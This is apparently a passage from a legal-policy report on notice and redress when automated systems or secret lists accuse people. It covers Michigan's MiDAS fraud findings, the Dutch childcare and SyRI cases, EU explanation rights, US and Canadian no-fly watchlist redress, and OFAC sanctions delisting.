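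Parents then had to prove their innocence without knowing what evidence would be enough. Officials rejected documents as incomplete, often without saying what was missing. Objections took years, and the authority did not give the courts complete files.

Another rule made the consequences much worse. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost, and if they could not show that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not document €400 of her contribution owed all €12,000.

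The courts were slow to stop this. In 2017 the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, ruled in a CAF 11 case that the authority should not have stopped the payments. But the court had accepted the rule on full repayment for years, and continued to do so until October 2019, when it held that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount. The following month the Donner committee found that the authority had been institutionally biased against the CAF 11 parents and recommended compensation. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the wider affair had affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned in January 2021.

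The government pays each parent it recognizes as a victim at least €30,000, and each of their children between €2,000 and €10,000, depending on age. Applications closed at the end of 2023. By 2025 about 69,000 parents had applied, and officials had recognized more than 40,000 of them. Parents who lost more than €30,000 can apply for additional compensation, which requires a separate assessment. Many were still waiting for that assessment more than ten years after the authority stopped the first CAF 11 payments.

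## What courts have required by way of notice and explanation

Parents in the Dutch childcare affair could not clear themselves because officials would not tell them which documents were missing. Courts in several countries have had to decide how much an agency must tell people in that position when software produced the accusation. The evidence in the cases below consisted of wage reports, test scores and care assessments. It was not secret, but the people affected could not see how the software had used it.

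### How MiDAS inferred fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Programmers wrote its rules, and it used no machine learning. Until August 2015, the agency could use MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, find them guilty and set their penalties without an employee reviewing their cases.

The fullest description of how these cases began comes from the dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a 2023 decision of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. Some began when a former employer objected to a claim and the agency accepted the objection without question. In others, MiDAS compared benefits with the wages an employer had reported for the quarter. It divided those wages by 13 and treated the result as weekly income, much as Robodebt did with annual income.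 Someone who started a job in March therefore seemed to have been working in January too.

MiDAS then issued a questionnaire about "possible ineligibility or disqualification", which did not contain the word "fraud". Claimants had ten days from the mailing date to reply. One question was whether they had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored anyone who answered no. The other was why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers:

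| Answer | What MiDAS concluded |
|---|---|
| I needed the money; someone else reported for me; someone else filed my claim | Fraud |
| I had not been paid yet; I reported net pay; I did not understand how to report; I thought my employer reported for me | Overpayment by mistake |
| Other | Nothing: the case left the automatic process |
| No reply within ten days | Fraud |

A claimant who had reported everything correctly could only choose "other". Answering that they had needed the money counted as fraud, though most people on unemployment benefits need the money.

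Most of the automatic fraud findings were made because the claimant had not replied, according to the US Department of Labor. MiDAS searched claims up to six years old, so it often accused people who had moved or had long since stopped using their online accounts. The people who sued alleged that the agency posted questionnaires to those accounts without alerting anyone, although the evidence showed that it had emailed two of them a general prompt to check their accounts and mailed forms to the last known addresses of two others. The post office returned thousands of letters to the agency as undeliverable, and the agency did not follow them up. State auditors found that more than 90 percent of calls to the number on the fraud letters went unanswered.

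Claimants had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, with interest of 1 percent a month. The dissenting judge calculated that a $400 overpayment would grow to $3,232 after four years. The agency collected by garnishing wages and intercepting tax refunds. Michelle Davison learned that she owed $6,962 when the agency took her federal refund, about 18 months after the finding. Patti Jo Cahoo found a debt of $34,475 on her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy.

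### How often MiDAS was wrong

The best-known error rate is 93 percent. Associated Press (2017) attributed it to a state review of 22,427 automatic decisions, citing a member of Congress who had asked for the inquiry. Cahoo's lawyers credited the state's Auditor General, but later conceded that the state had never produced such a report and that they had taken the number from news articles.

The agency's final count, in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), is better evidence. It covers fraud findings that nobody had appealed:

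| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency therefore reversed about 44,000 fraud findings, or seven in ten. In most of these cases it still believed it had overpaid the person, but no longer believed she had meant to cheat. MiDAS had no evidence of intent, so it was much worse at identifying fraud than overpayments.

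Investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85 and 44 percent does not measure their contribution exactly. They also worked from the software's assumptions. Wage averaging accounted for 72 percent of reversals in an interim count of the cases they had handled, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages. Employers often did not, so some of the people the agency cleared may have worked while claiming benefits.

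### The Michigan lawsuits

Cahoo and four others sued contractors and state officials in federal court. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. They argued that no court had held it unlawful to keep using a computer system after reports of problems.

In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit held that the law already required notice and a chance to be heard before an agency took someone's benefits. Otherwise, the court reasoned, officials could escape that requirement whenever they bought new technology. When the officials blamed the software, MiDAS, for the false findings, the court replied that "MiDAS did not create itself" and that the officials had enforced its findings. At that stage, the judges had to assume that the allegations were true, including the alleged 93 percent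 error rate.

In 2021, with evidence to examine, the trial judge in the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* found that the questionnaire gave claimants "almost no notice whatsoever of the alleged misconduct". A later letter told them only that their actions indicated an intent to mislead. Another was adequate because it named the employer, the date the claimant had quit and the rule that disqualified her, but the agency sent it after finding fraud and setting the penalty. MiDAS evidently had the reason on file and could have included it in the questionnaire.

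The officials pointed out that the plaintiffs did not find the forms confusing. The judge answered that the plaintiffs had understood the words but had not learned why the agency suspected them.

In 2023 the appeals court nevertheless gave the two remaining officials immunity, without deciding whether the notices were lawful. The four remaining plaintiffs had stopped drawing benefits before MiDAS flagged them for fraud, and they lost money only months or years after the agency had sent letters explaining how to appeal. In the majority's view, no earlier case had clearly established that this sequence was unlawful. The majority agreed that software should not make findings about intent, but said it would have ruled the same way if employees had handled every step. The dissenting judge thought the plaintiffs had lost their property when the agency issued the fraud finding, so the questionnaire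 was their only warning beforehand.

The 2019 ruling still binds federal trial courts in the four states when an agency cuts off current benefits without notice, but the 2021 reasoning about what a notice must contain does not bind other courts. The law in those states remains unsettled on how much an agency must disclose before it makes a finding about people accused after their benefits have ended.

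The money came from a separate lawsuit under Michigan's constitution. Grant Bauserman had protested in time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 anyway. It declared its findings void that September and later repaid him. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held, four to three, that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional right to due process, unless the constitution assigns enforcement to another branch or the law already offers an adequate remedy. Two of the dissenters argued that only the legislature could create such a claim. The ruling binds only Michigan courts.

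The state settled for $20 million three months later. An earlier decision had limited the case to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after March 9, 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). About 3,000 people qualified (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The agency puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000 (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023), so roughly one in 13 received a share. Refunds after the agency's own review totaled more than $20.8 million.

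A different federal suit changed the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's procedure for fraud cases. Under the terms listed in the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), trained staff make every fraud finding, and the agency sends findings by mail as well as email, assigns wages to particular weeks, and does not collect while an appeal is pending.

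### Scores and formulas that nobody could test

MiDAS's arithmetic was simple once someone described it, but the Houston school district could not check a calculation it used to rate teachers. From 2011 to 2015, the district based its ratings partly on a statistical model that compared students' progress on standardized tests with the state average. The software company SAS produced the scores and treated its method as a trade secret. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined effectiveness by these scores.

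In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers argued that their right to call and cross-examine witnesses at a hearing before losing their jobs was useless if they could not find out whether software had calculated their scores correctly. The judge, in the Southern District of Texas, applied a 1970 rule that a school must give a teacher the reason for dismissal "in sufficient detail so as to enable him to show any error". The school district admitted that it never verified the scores and that a teacher who tried to reproduce hers would fail. The teachers' own expert had also failed, despite having much better access to the code than teachers had.

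The district also would not promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong. It told teachers that a correction would require paying to rerun the whole analysis and could change their colleagues' scores.

The judge let the due process claim go to trial. He rejected the separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to use, since the constitutional test for that is very lenient. He did not order SAS to reveal its method. He reasoned that if an agency cannot offer a fair hearing without exposing a trade secret, the company can keep the secret and the agency must stop relying on the score. The case settled before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that they cannot independently test, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the teachers' union AFT. The settlement binds only the Houston district, and other courts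 are free to disagree with the opinion.

*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho, whose care the state paid for through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The state set each person's annual budget with a statistical formula in a spreadsheet. When many budgets fell, the notices did not adequately explain why, and the state refused to disclose the formula, which it considered a trade secret, until a federal judge ordered it to.

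The state had fitted the formula to past spending data after discarding about two thirds of the records, and had not kept testing its accuracy. In 2016 the judge held that the formula produced arbitrary results and that participants had no fair way to challenge them. He required the state to fix both problems, and in a settlement approved the following year the state agreed to develop a new method. Because the case was a class action, the ruling covered everyone in the program. It does not bind courts in other states, but the federal appeals court for the western states had upheld an earlier order in the case, and that court's reasoning about notice carries more weight in those states.

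### The Dutch SyRI judgment

European courts have dealt with similar problems through privacy and data protection law. SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government program that combined personal records, such as those on taxes, benefits, housing and debts, and used a risk model to pick out people for fraud investigators to examine. The law did not require the state to tell people that the model had flagged them.

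Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued, and the District Court of The Hague ruled in their favor on February 5, 2020. The state said it used a simple decision tree and no self-learning software, but the court could not verify this because the state disclosed neither the model nor the risk indicators. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim but held that the law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because people could not check the system or defend themselves against a risk report.

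The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding force, and the government did not appeal. A Dutch trial court cannot bind judges elsewhere, but the basis for the ruling, Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, applies in every Council of Europe country. The court also treated the secret flag itself as a serious interference with private life, even if the person had not lost a benefit. The American cases did not address that earlier stage.

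### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed explanations in more detail on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how the firm had assessed her, and litigation over its answer reached the EU court.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a person subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell people how far different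 personal data would have changed the result.

If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access case by case. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule.

The ruling binds national courts throughout the EU when they apply this part of the GDPR. Two limits on the right matter for fraud cases. It covers only decisions that software makes without real human involvement, although the court had already held in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can count as such a decision. Governments can also restrict access by law for purposes such as preventing crime or protecting tax revenue, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

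Ordinary administrative law may provide some of the missing protection. De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, compares how 11 legal systems would treat a hypothetical tax fraud penalty that the authority explains only by saying an algorithm produced it. Courts in Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Britain would probably annul it for lack of reasons. In Germany and Estonia, the problem would instead be lack of proof. De Bellis doubts that the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act would help, because the act's list of high-risk systems excludes software that detects financial fraud.

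### What a notice has to contain

The Houston rule works as a general test: could a person who has done nothing wrong use the notice to find the mistake and prove it? No court has set out a complete list of contents, but taken together the rulings suggest that an agency should include:

1. the accusation, with the rule, the dates and the amount at stake;
2. the facts it relied on and where each came from;
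3. how it got from those facts to the suspicion, including any assumption the software made;
4. what evidence would change the result, and how and when to send it;
5. who will decide, and what happens if no answer arrives.

The agency must also send the notice early enough and by a route likely to reach the person. The US Supreme Court held in *Jones v. Flowers* (2006) that when a mailed notice of a tax sale comes back undelivered, the state must take further reasonable steps to notify the owner if it can.

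Suppose a woman drew $300 a week in unemployment benefits for six weeks, until February 14, and started a job at a food company on February 23. By the end of March she had earned $3,900. The agency's software divides that by 13, concludes that she earned $300 in every week of the quarter, and flags her for fraud. An inadequate notice might read:

> A question has come up about your eligibility for benefits. Please complete the enclosed form within 10 days. If you do not reply, we will decide your case using the information we have. False statements can lead to repayment, penalties and prosecution.

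She has no way of knowing that her starting date matters. With an adequate notice, she would:

> We are checking whether we overpaid you between January 4 and February 14, 2026. We have not made a decision, and we will not collect any money while we check. You reported no earnings for those six weeks. Lakeside Foods reported paying you $3,900 between January 1 and March 31, but did not tell us which weeks you worked. Our software spread the total evenly over 13 weeks, which comes to $300 a week. We have no other evidence that you worked while claiming. If you started after February 14, please tell us the date. A pay stub or a letter from Lakeside Foods would help, and we are also asking the company. If you did work in those six weeks, please tell us what you earned and why you did not report it. You can reply by phone, mail or online until June 15. An employee will read your answer and make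 the decision. If we do not hear from you, we will try to contact you again, and we will not treat silence as proof of fraud. The most you might have to repay is $1,800, plus a penalty if we find you misled us on purpose. You can ask for copies of the records we used, and you can appeal before we collect anything.

The second notice would also help the agency, because an official who had to approve the sentence about having no other evidence might well ask the employer for the dates first and never send the letter.

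A learned score may have no single assumption to disclose. The agency could instead give the facts that raised the score most and the changes that would have brought it below the threshold, as the EU court suggested. That would expose a wrong fact, such as someone else's address, but might not expose an error in the calculation, which was the Houston teachers' concern. Landau and colleagues therefore want agencies to keep records of each version of the software so they can reproduce a decision when someone challenges it. They add that in some cases the person's lawyers and experts may need to examine the code and data.

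### The agencies' objections

The Dutch government defended SyRI's secrecy by arguing that people who knew the risk indicators could change their behavior to avoid them. The court gave more weight to the law's lack of any other adequate check, such as prior review of each project by an independent party. French law reflects the same worry. It normally lets people obtain the source code behind an automated decision, but De Bellis notes an exception for preventing offenses, which would cover tax fraud.

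The objection that disclosure helps fraudsters avoid detection is stronger against publishing a whole model than against telling one person which records led to her case. Knowing that a wage report from Lakeside Foods led to a case would not help a fraudster avoid detection. The objection is stronger for payment fraud, where a thief who learned that a new phone had triggered the hold would use an old one next time. Even then, an agency or bank could tell the customer which payment it had stopped and what proof would release it.

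The Michigan trial judge found that the state could have given a basic reason just by editing its standard forms. He thought the state gained little, if anything, by leaving the reason out, since it has no interest in falsely accusing honest people. In 2019 the appeals court had accepted saving money as a legitimate aim under the *Mathews* test, but not one that outweighed the need for notice. Investigating replies to the notices costs more than editing a form, but Michigan ended up reviewing more than 62,000 findings by hand anyway, after it had already taken some of the money.

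The need for speed is a serious argument for sanctions freezes, but it hardly applied to MiDAS, which often examined years-old claims from people who no longer received benefits. Giving them a month to reply instead of ten days would have burdened the state very little.

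## Challenging a place on a travel watchlist

Michigan could have told claimants why it suspected them without putting anyone at risk. The US government has a better reason to keep its terrorist watchlist secret, since explaining a listing might expose an informant or warn a suspect. Its general policy is not even to confirm that a person is listed, which makes a mistake very hard to contest.

### What happens to a complaint

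A traveler who has trouble at an airport or border can file an online complaint with the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs. She describes what happened, for instance that she could not print a boarding pass or that officers search her whenever she lands. She usually doesn't know the cause, which could be a record about someone with a similar name, a record about her, an old criminal case or random selection.

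DHS TRIP passes a traveler's complaint to the Threat Screening Center, where staff check whether the traveler is the person in any watchlist record. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, about 2 percent of applicants match a record. Of 370 people who believed in 2022 that they were listed, nine were.

If screeners have been confusing a traveler with someone on a watchlist, the remedy is fairly simple. TSA adds her to its Cleared List, and the border agency, CBP, creates a record so that its officers know not to pull her aside for that match again. The reply letter she receives may include a seven-digit redress number to enter when she books a flight. Unlike her name and birth date, the number is unique to her, so the software can tell her apart from the listed person.

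Most people who apply for redress have no connection to the watchlist, and the reply they receive tells them little. *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a staff report from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, found that DHS generally does not tell travelers why officers keep singling them out.

GAO counted roughly 20,000 complaints from US persons between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 involved the watchlist:

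| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Screeners had confused the person with someone on the watchlist | 21 |
| On the watchlist, no change | 171 |
| On the watchlist, moved to a less restrictive part | 9 |
| On the watchlist, removed | 88 |

Of the people who complained, 268 were on the list, and officials removed a third of them. A removal doesn't prove that the original listing was wrong, because the person may since have cut ties with a suspect. People who complain may also have better cases than those who don't. Still, fewer than 6,000 US persons are on the list, so complaints led officials to review only about one in 20 of their records.

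Misidentification is more common than the 21 cases suggest. The oversight board found that 40 percent of people initially flagged as possible matches turn out to be someone else, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. Presumably screeners clear up most of these mistakes after a delay, and the travelers never file complaints.

### *Latif v. Holder* and the 2015 changes

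Until 2015, even people who could not fly at all were not told whether they were on the No Fly List. After the Terrorist Screening Center reviewed a case, DHS TRIP sent the person a letter saying that the review was complete. A group of US citizens and permanent residents challenged this procedure in *Latif v. Holder*, and in 2014 Judge Anna Brown of the federal district court in Oregon ruled for them.

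Brown applied the *Mathews* factors. The travelers had a strong interest, since a flying ban can separate people from family and work abroad for years. The risk of error was high because the government needed only reasonable suspicion and compiled the record alone. Someone who didn't know the accusation could not correct it, and any court that reviewed the listing would see the same one-sided record. Brown accepted that the government had a strong interest in national security, but she thought it could protect its secrets and still give people an unclassified summary, or show the reasons to a lawyer with a security clearance. She left the design of the new procedure to the government.

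The revised version applies only to US persons on the No Fly List. The D.C. Circuit's *Saad Bin Khalid v. Todd Blanche* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, describes the steps:

1. DHS TRIP tells the traveler whether she is on the No Fly List.
2. If she is, she can ask why. A second letter identifies the criterion she meets and, where possible, summarizes the unclassified evidence.
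3. She can reply and send evidence of her own.
4. The center considers her reply. It either removes her or recommends to the head of TSA, the Administrator, that she stay on the list.
5. The Administrator keeps her on the list, removes her or sends the case back to the center with questions.
6. She can ask a federal appeals court to review the Administrator's order.

Few people get far in this process. In the period GAO studied, nine US persons asked why they were on the No Fly List. One moved to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open when the period ended. One person took a case to the Administrator and stayed on the list.

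### *Kashem v. Barr*

Four of the *Latif* plaintiffs, all US citizens never charged with a crime, were still on the No Fly List and challenged the new procedure too. By the time the appeals court ruled in October 2019, each had been unable to fly for more than nine years, according to the ACLU (2019), the civil liberties group that represented them. The ACLU's *Kashem, et al. v. Barr, et al* describes their objections that the government still kept its full reasons secret, withheld evidence, including evidence in the men's favor, and refused a live hearing where they could question witnesses and show that they were credible.

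The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled against them. It held that the No Fly criteria were not too vague merely because they require officials to predict future crimes. Justia's *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a summary of the decision, adds that the judges found the criteria reasonably clear when applied to the conduct alleged against these men. On procedure, the court weighed the *Mathews* factors as Brown had, but this time they favored the government, because the men now knew their status and some of the reasons for it, and the additional safeguards they wanted would have put intelligence at risk.

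The usefulness of an unclassified summary depends on what officials put in it. Saad bin Khalid, a US citizen who spent part of his childhood in Pakistan, was 16 or 17 when FBI agents questioned him in 2012 about his contacts there. In 2019 an airline refused to let him board a flight from Pakistan to the United States, and he complained to DHS TRIP. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Opinion About the No Fly List* (2026), the summary he received mentioned concerns about his "association with a known terrorist organization" and about his candor in the 2012 interview.

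That summary would fail the test from the Houston teachers' case, because an innocent person could not use it to find a mistake. It did not name the organization or identify which answer the FBI disbelieved. Khalid could only reply that he had been a minor, had told the truth as he remembered it and had no ties to terrorists. He suspected the government was relying on statements by his estranged mother, but had no way to check. The Administrator kept him on the list in June 2022.

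In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld that order, reasoning that people have no fundamental right to travel by airplane, that Khalid could use other transport, and that DHS TRIP gives people on the No Fly List adequate process. The judges also read the secret evidence, without Khalid or his lawyers, and concluded that it justified the listing. This kind of review protects against listings with no evidence behind them, such as Rahinah Ibrahim's placement on the No Fly List because of a misread form. It is weaker against a false but plausible tip, which only the accused person might be able to refute.

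Judges have disagreed about how independent the Administrator's review is. In the companion case on the wider watchlist, the majority wrote that the Administrator examines all the information supporting a listing. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote in dissent that the Administrator sees mainly the traveler's submissions and the center's recommendation, and that the center does not routinely hand over its whole file. If she is right, the Administrator is poorly placed to notice that the center has misjudged the evidence.

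### People who can fly but face repeated searches

Most people on the watchlist can still board a plane, but they may face searches and long interviews whenever they travel. Twenty-three people who believed they were listed sued, arguing that the watchlist interfered with their travel at home and abroad and falsely branded them as terrorists. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for them in 2019, but the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Elhady v. Kable* (2021).

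An American court deciding a due process claim first asks whether the government has deprived the person of life, liberty or property, and only then how much procedure the person should have received. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), the Fourth Circuit found no such deprivation, so it did not reach the second question. According to Justia's summary, the court reasoned that history and precedent give the government latitude to regulate travel and guard the borders. The judges thought the typical delays were much like those other travelers face.

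The court rejected the claim about reputation for two reasons, according to South Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2021). The plaintiffs had not shown that the government disclosed their status publicly, and damage to reputation counts as a loss of liberty only if it comes with a more tangible loss, such as the loss of a job or legal right.

| | No Fly List (*Kashem*) | Wider watchlist (*Elhady*) |
|---|---|---|
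| Main burden | No flights | Searches, delays and questioning |
| Does the burden affect a protected liberty? | Yes | No |
| Does the court weigh the risk of error? | Yes, against national security | No |
| What US persons can learn | Their status, the criterion and possibly a summary | Generally nothing |
| Outcome | The 2015 procedure is enough | The Constitution requires no further procedure |

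Under *Elhady*, the accuracy of the list is legally irrelevant, because the answer at the first step would be the same even if half the records were wrong. The comparison with ordinary delays is also open to question, because a traveler picked at random on one trip will probably pass normally on the next, while someone on the watchlist may be searched on every trip for years. That duration would count under *Mathews*, but only for people who get past the first step.

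The Sixth and Tenth Circuits had already upheld the watchlist (Halliday and Hanna, 2021, *Case Summary*). In an opinion by Willett (2021), the Fifth Circuit then ruled against Abdulaziz Ghedi, a businessman who said his trouble at airports began when he refused to become an informant.

A newer case may test the requirement of a tangible loss. Saadiq Long, an Air Force veteran, says TSA denied him credentials he needed to work as a truck driver. Losing access to a job is much closer to the kind of loss the *Elhady* plaintiffs failed to show. In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that the denial was an injury a court could remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Air Force Veteran’s Suit Over Watchlist Status Revived on Appeal* (2025). The ruling lets Long continue his lawsuit but does not decide whether his listing was lawful.

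### Removal from the list and *FBI v. Fikre*

Suing sometimes gets a person removed from the watchlist without a court ruling. When the center learns that someone who has complained to DHS TRIP has also sued, it gives the relevant agencies ten days to send updates that might affect the person's status. If the person no longer meets the criteria, officials can remove her from the list. The government can then argue that the lawsuit is moot, meaning the court has nothing left to decide.

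The government made that argument against Yonas Fikre, a US citizen born in Sudan. He said that FBI agents had offered to help get him off the No Fly List if he informed on members of his religious community, and that the government had listed him because of his race, national origin and religion. The government removed him in May 2016 without explaining why it had listed him, and the district court dismissed his case. After the Ninth Circuit revived it, an official declared that Fikre would not be put back on the list "based on the currently available information". The district court dismissed the case again, and the Ninth Circuit revived it again.

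In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Fikre. The legal journalist Howe (2024) explains in *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward* that a defendant who stops the disputed conduct has a "formidable burden" to show that it will not recur. Otherwise the defendant could stop, wait for the court to dismiss the case and start again. The government's declaration covered only what officials already knew about Fikre, and left open whether they would list him again if he did similar things in the future, such as attending a particular mosque or refusing another request to inform.

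The victory was limited because the government can still show later that the case is moot. Justice Neil Gorsuch called the judgment "a provisional one", according to The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case*. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, added that the government need not reveal classified information to show that the case is moot. People who challenge a particular TSA order in an appeals court are in a weaker position because, as Pillard's dissent notes, the D.C. Circuit has held that the center can moot such a case by removing the person from the watchlist.

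Khalid was still on both the No Fly List and the wider watchlist that includes it. He wanted to challenge his place on the wider watchlist because he blamed it for searches at the border and delays to his wife's visa. Only a district court can hear that challenge, but only an appeals court can set aside a TSA order about the No Fly List. Taking him off the watchlist would also have taken him off the No Fly List, which would have undone the TSA order. The D.C. Circuit therefore held, by two votes to one, that the district court could not hear his case while the order stood.

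In effect, Khalid has to get off the harsher list before he can contest the milder one. The majority thought this only a delay, because he can file a new complaint the next time he has trouble traveling and the center would consider it afresh. Pillard objected that an order removing him from the watchlist would bind the center, not TSA. In her view, it didn't matter if his removal also made the TSA order pointless, because the center can remove him itself at any time.

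### What the oversight board proposed

In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended changes to the redress program, including letting lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence. In a case like Khalid's, such a lawyer could find out whether the accusation rested on his mother's statements and argue that she was unreliable. But the lawyer could not repeat the evidence to Khalid, and so could not ask him the most useful questions. Only people who can afford a cleared lawyer would benefit, unless the government paid.

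Deadlines would help. Khalid complained in 2019 and received his final decision in 2022, and GAO has recommended time limits for the whole process. A deadline needs a consequence, though, because officials have little reason to meet it if the traveler stays on the list when they miss it.

The board divided over recommendation 7, which would have the government confirm to US persons that they are on the Selectee List if officers have repeatedly sent them for extra screening and they have filed a complaint. Without that confirmation, a person who complains has to refute an accusation she can only guess at. The government already confirms No Fly status to US persons, even though it considers people on that list more dangerous than those on the Selectee List.

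The argument against telling travelers that they are listed for extra searches is the one the FBI makes for its general policy of not disclosing watchlist status. A suspect who learns that he is listed may change his behavior, destroy evidence or work out how investigators found him. The comparison with the No Fly List is also imperfect, because someone who cannot board any flight already has good reason to think he is listed, while someone who keeps getting searched may blame bad luck.

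How much confirmation would reveal depends on how many searches have already happened. Suppose that 1 in 57,000 Americans is on the list, that officers search listed people on every trip, and that they search everyone else at random on 1 trip in 20. After *n* searches in a row, the chance that a traveler is listed is

1 / (1 + 57,000 / 20^*n*)

| Searches in a row | Chance of being listed |
|---|---|
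| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 5 | 98% |

A terrorist would learn something he could not have worked out if officials confirmed that he was listed after three searches, but almost nothing new if they did so after five. The random search rate is invented, and the calculation ignores people whom screeners confuse with someone else, who would also be searched repeatedly. But it suggests that the number of searches the rule required would matter a great deal. Confirmation alone would also be of limited use to an innocent person, who needs to know the reasons for the listing.

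Foreigners do not learn their status under the current procedure and would not under this proposal. Travis LeBlanc, a board member, suggested giving redress to citizens of other countries, including close allies. President Trump dismissed the board's Democratic members, including LeBlanc, within days of the report's release.

### Canada's answer to delay

Canada runs its no-fly program, Passenger Protect, under the Secure Air Travel Act. A listed person who is denied boarding has 60 days to ask the public safety minister to remove her name, and the minister must give her a chance to make her case. If the minister does not decide within 120 days, or within a longer period the law allows, her name comes off the list. Before a 2019 amendment, failure to decide in time counted as a refusal.

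Under Canada's Secure Air Travel Act, a listed traveler can appeal to the Federal Court, where a judge can hear secret evidence without the traveler present but must give the traveler a summary of it. The judge can also appoint security-cleared lawyers to challenge the evidence, whether or not the traveler can pay. In 2022 the court heard appeals by Bhagat Singh Brar and Parvkar Singh Dulai and left both on the list. The act's removal procedure is for people who have been unable to board, so travelers who only face extra searches cannot use it.

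## Challenging a sanctions listing

Anyone on a sanctions list can find out that they are on it, because the authorities publish the names. Finding out why is harder, and the freeze usually starts before the person can answer. What they can do next depends on whose list it is:

| | United States | European Union | United Nations (ISIL and Al-Qaida list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the person learns the reasons | After the freeze, sometimes from a press release | With the listing | With the listing, in a short public summary |
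| What evidence they see | Unclassified parts of the file, often heavily blacked out | The Council's file, except confidential parts | Whatever governments agree to disclose |
| Who reviews | OFAC, then a federal judge | The General Court, then the Court of Justice | An independent Ombudsperson, who reports to a Security Council committee |
| How strictly | Could OFAC's own file reasonably support the decision? | Has the Council proved at least one sufficient reason? | Is there a credible basis for the listing today? |
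| How often listings fall | Rarely in court | Fairly often, but the person may stay listed | In most completed cases |

### What OFAC has to show

To list someone, OFAC needs only reasonable cause to believe that they meet the criteria in a presidential order, such as having helped an organization already under sanctions. Its staff set out the case in an evidentiary memorandum. According to *US Treasury Department Blacklisting and the Barriers to Delisting* (Gordon, 2025), courts have let OFAC rely on news articles, internet sources, hearsay and intelligence reports, and OFAC has no duty to look for evidence in the person's favor. Gordon draws on experience challenging listings and strongly criticizes the process.

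A listed person can petition OFAC to reconsider as often as they like. They can argue that the listing never had a sufficient basis or that circumstances have changed, and they can offer remedies such as resigning from a company. OFAC has no deadline for answering (Paulsen, Maloney and Thibideau 2026, in *Sanctions 2026*). On request, it supplies a "courtesy document" listing its unclassified sources. Obtaining the memorandum behind the listing usually takes a lawsuit or a freedom of information request.

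Gordon estimates that OFAC has denied about 90 percent of petitions disputing the basis for a listing, and has granted none since 2017. This is a professional impression, as there seem to be no public figures. *Due Process Is in the Details* (Chachko 2019) reports that OFAC removes hundreds of names a year. Both can be true because people also come off the list when they die or change their conduct, and OFAC can remove them without admitting that its evidence was wrong.

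Someone whose petition fails can sue. Courts apply the same arbitrary and capricious standard that the foreign students used against DHS, but in sanctions cases they also give the government "extreme deference" on national security. They ask whether the evidence in OFAC's file could reasonably support the listing, even if other evidence weighs against it.

*Nabizada v. Blinken* (LAW.co, 2026), a ruling from August 2026, shows how hard it is to challenge a listing when the evidence is classified. OFAC listed Kamaluddin Nabizada in May 2022 for helping a branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard sell oil. Its press release also described him as a former Afghan diplomat in Moscow and linked him to a corruption scheme at Kabul Bank. He denied both claims in his petition. OFAC took 17 months to refuse the petition, and explained that it had based the listing on neither claim. The judge upheld the oil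 accusation after reading classified evidence that Nabizada and his lawyers could not see. Nabizada knew of that accusation from the press release, but he had no way to test the evidence for it.

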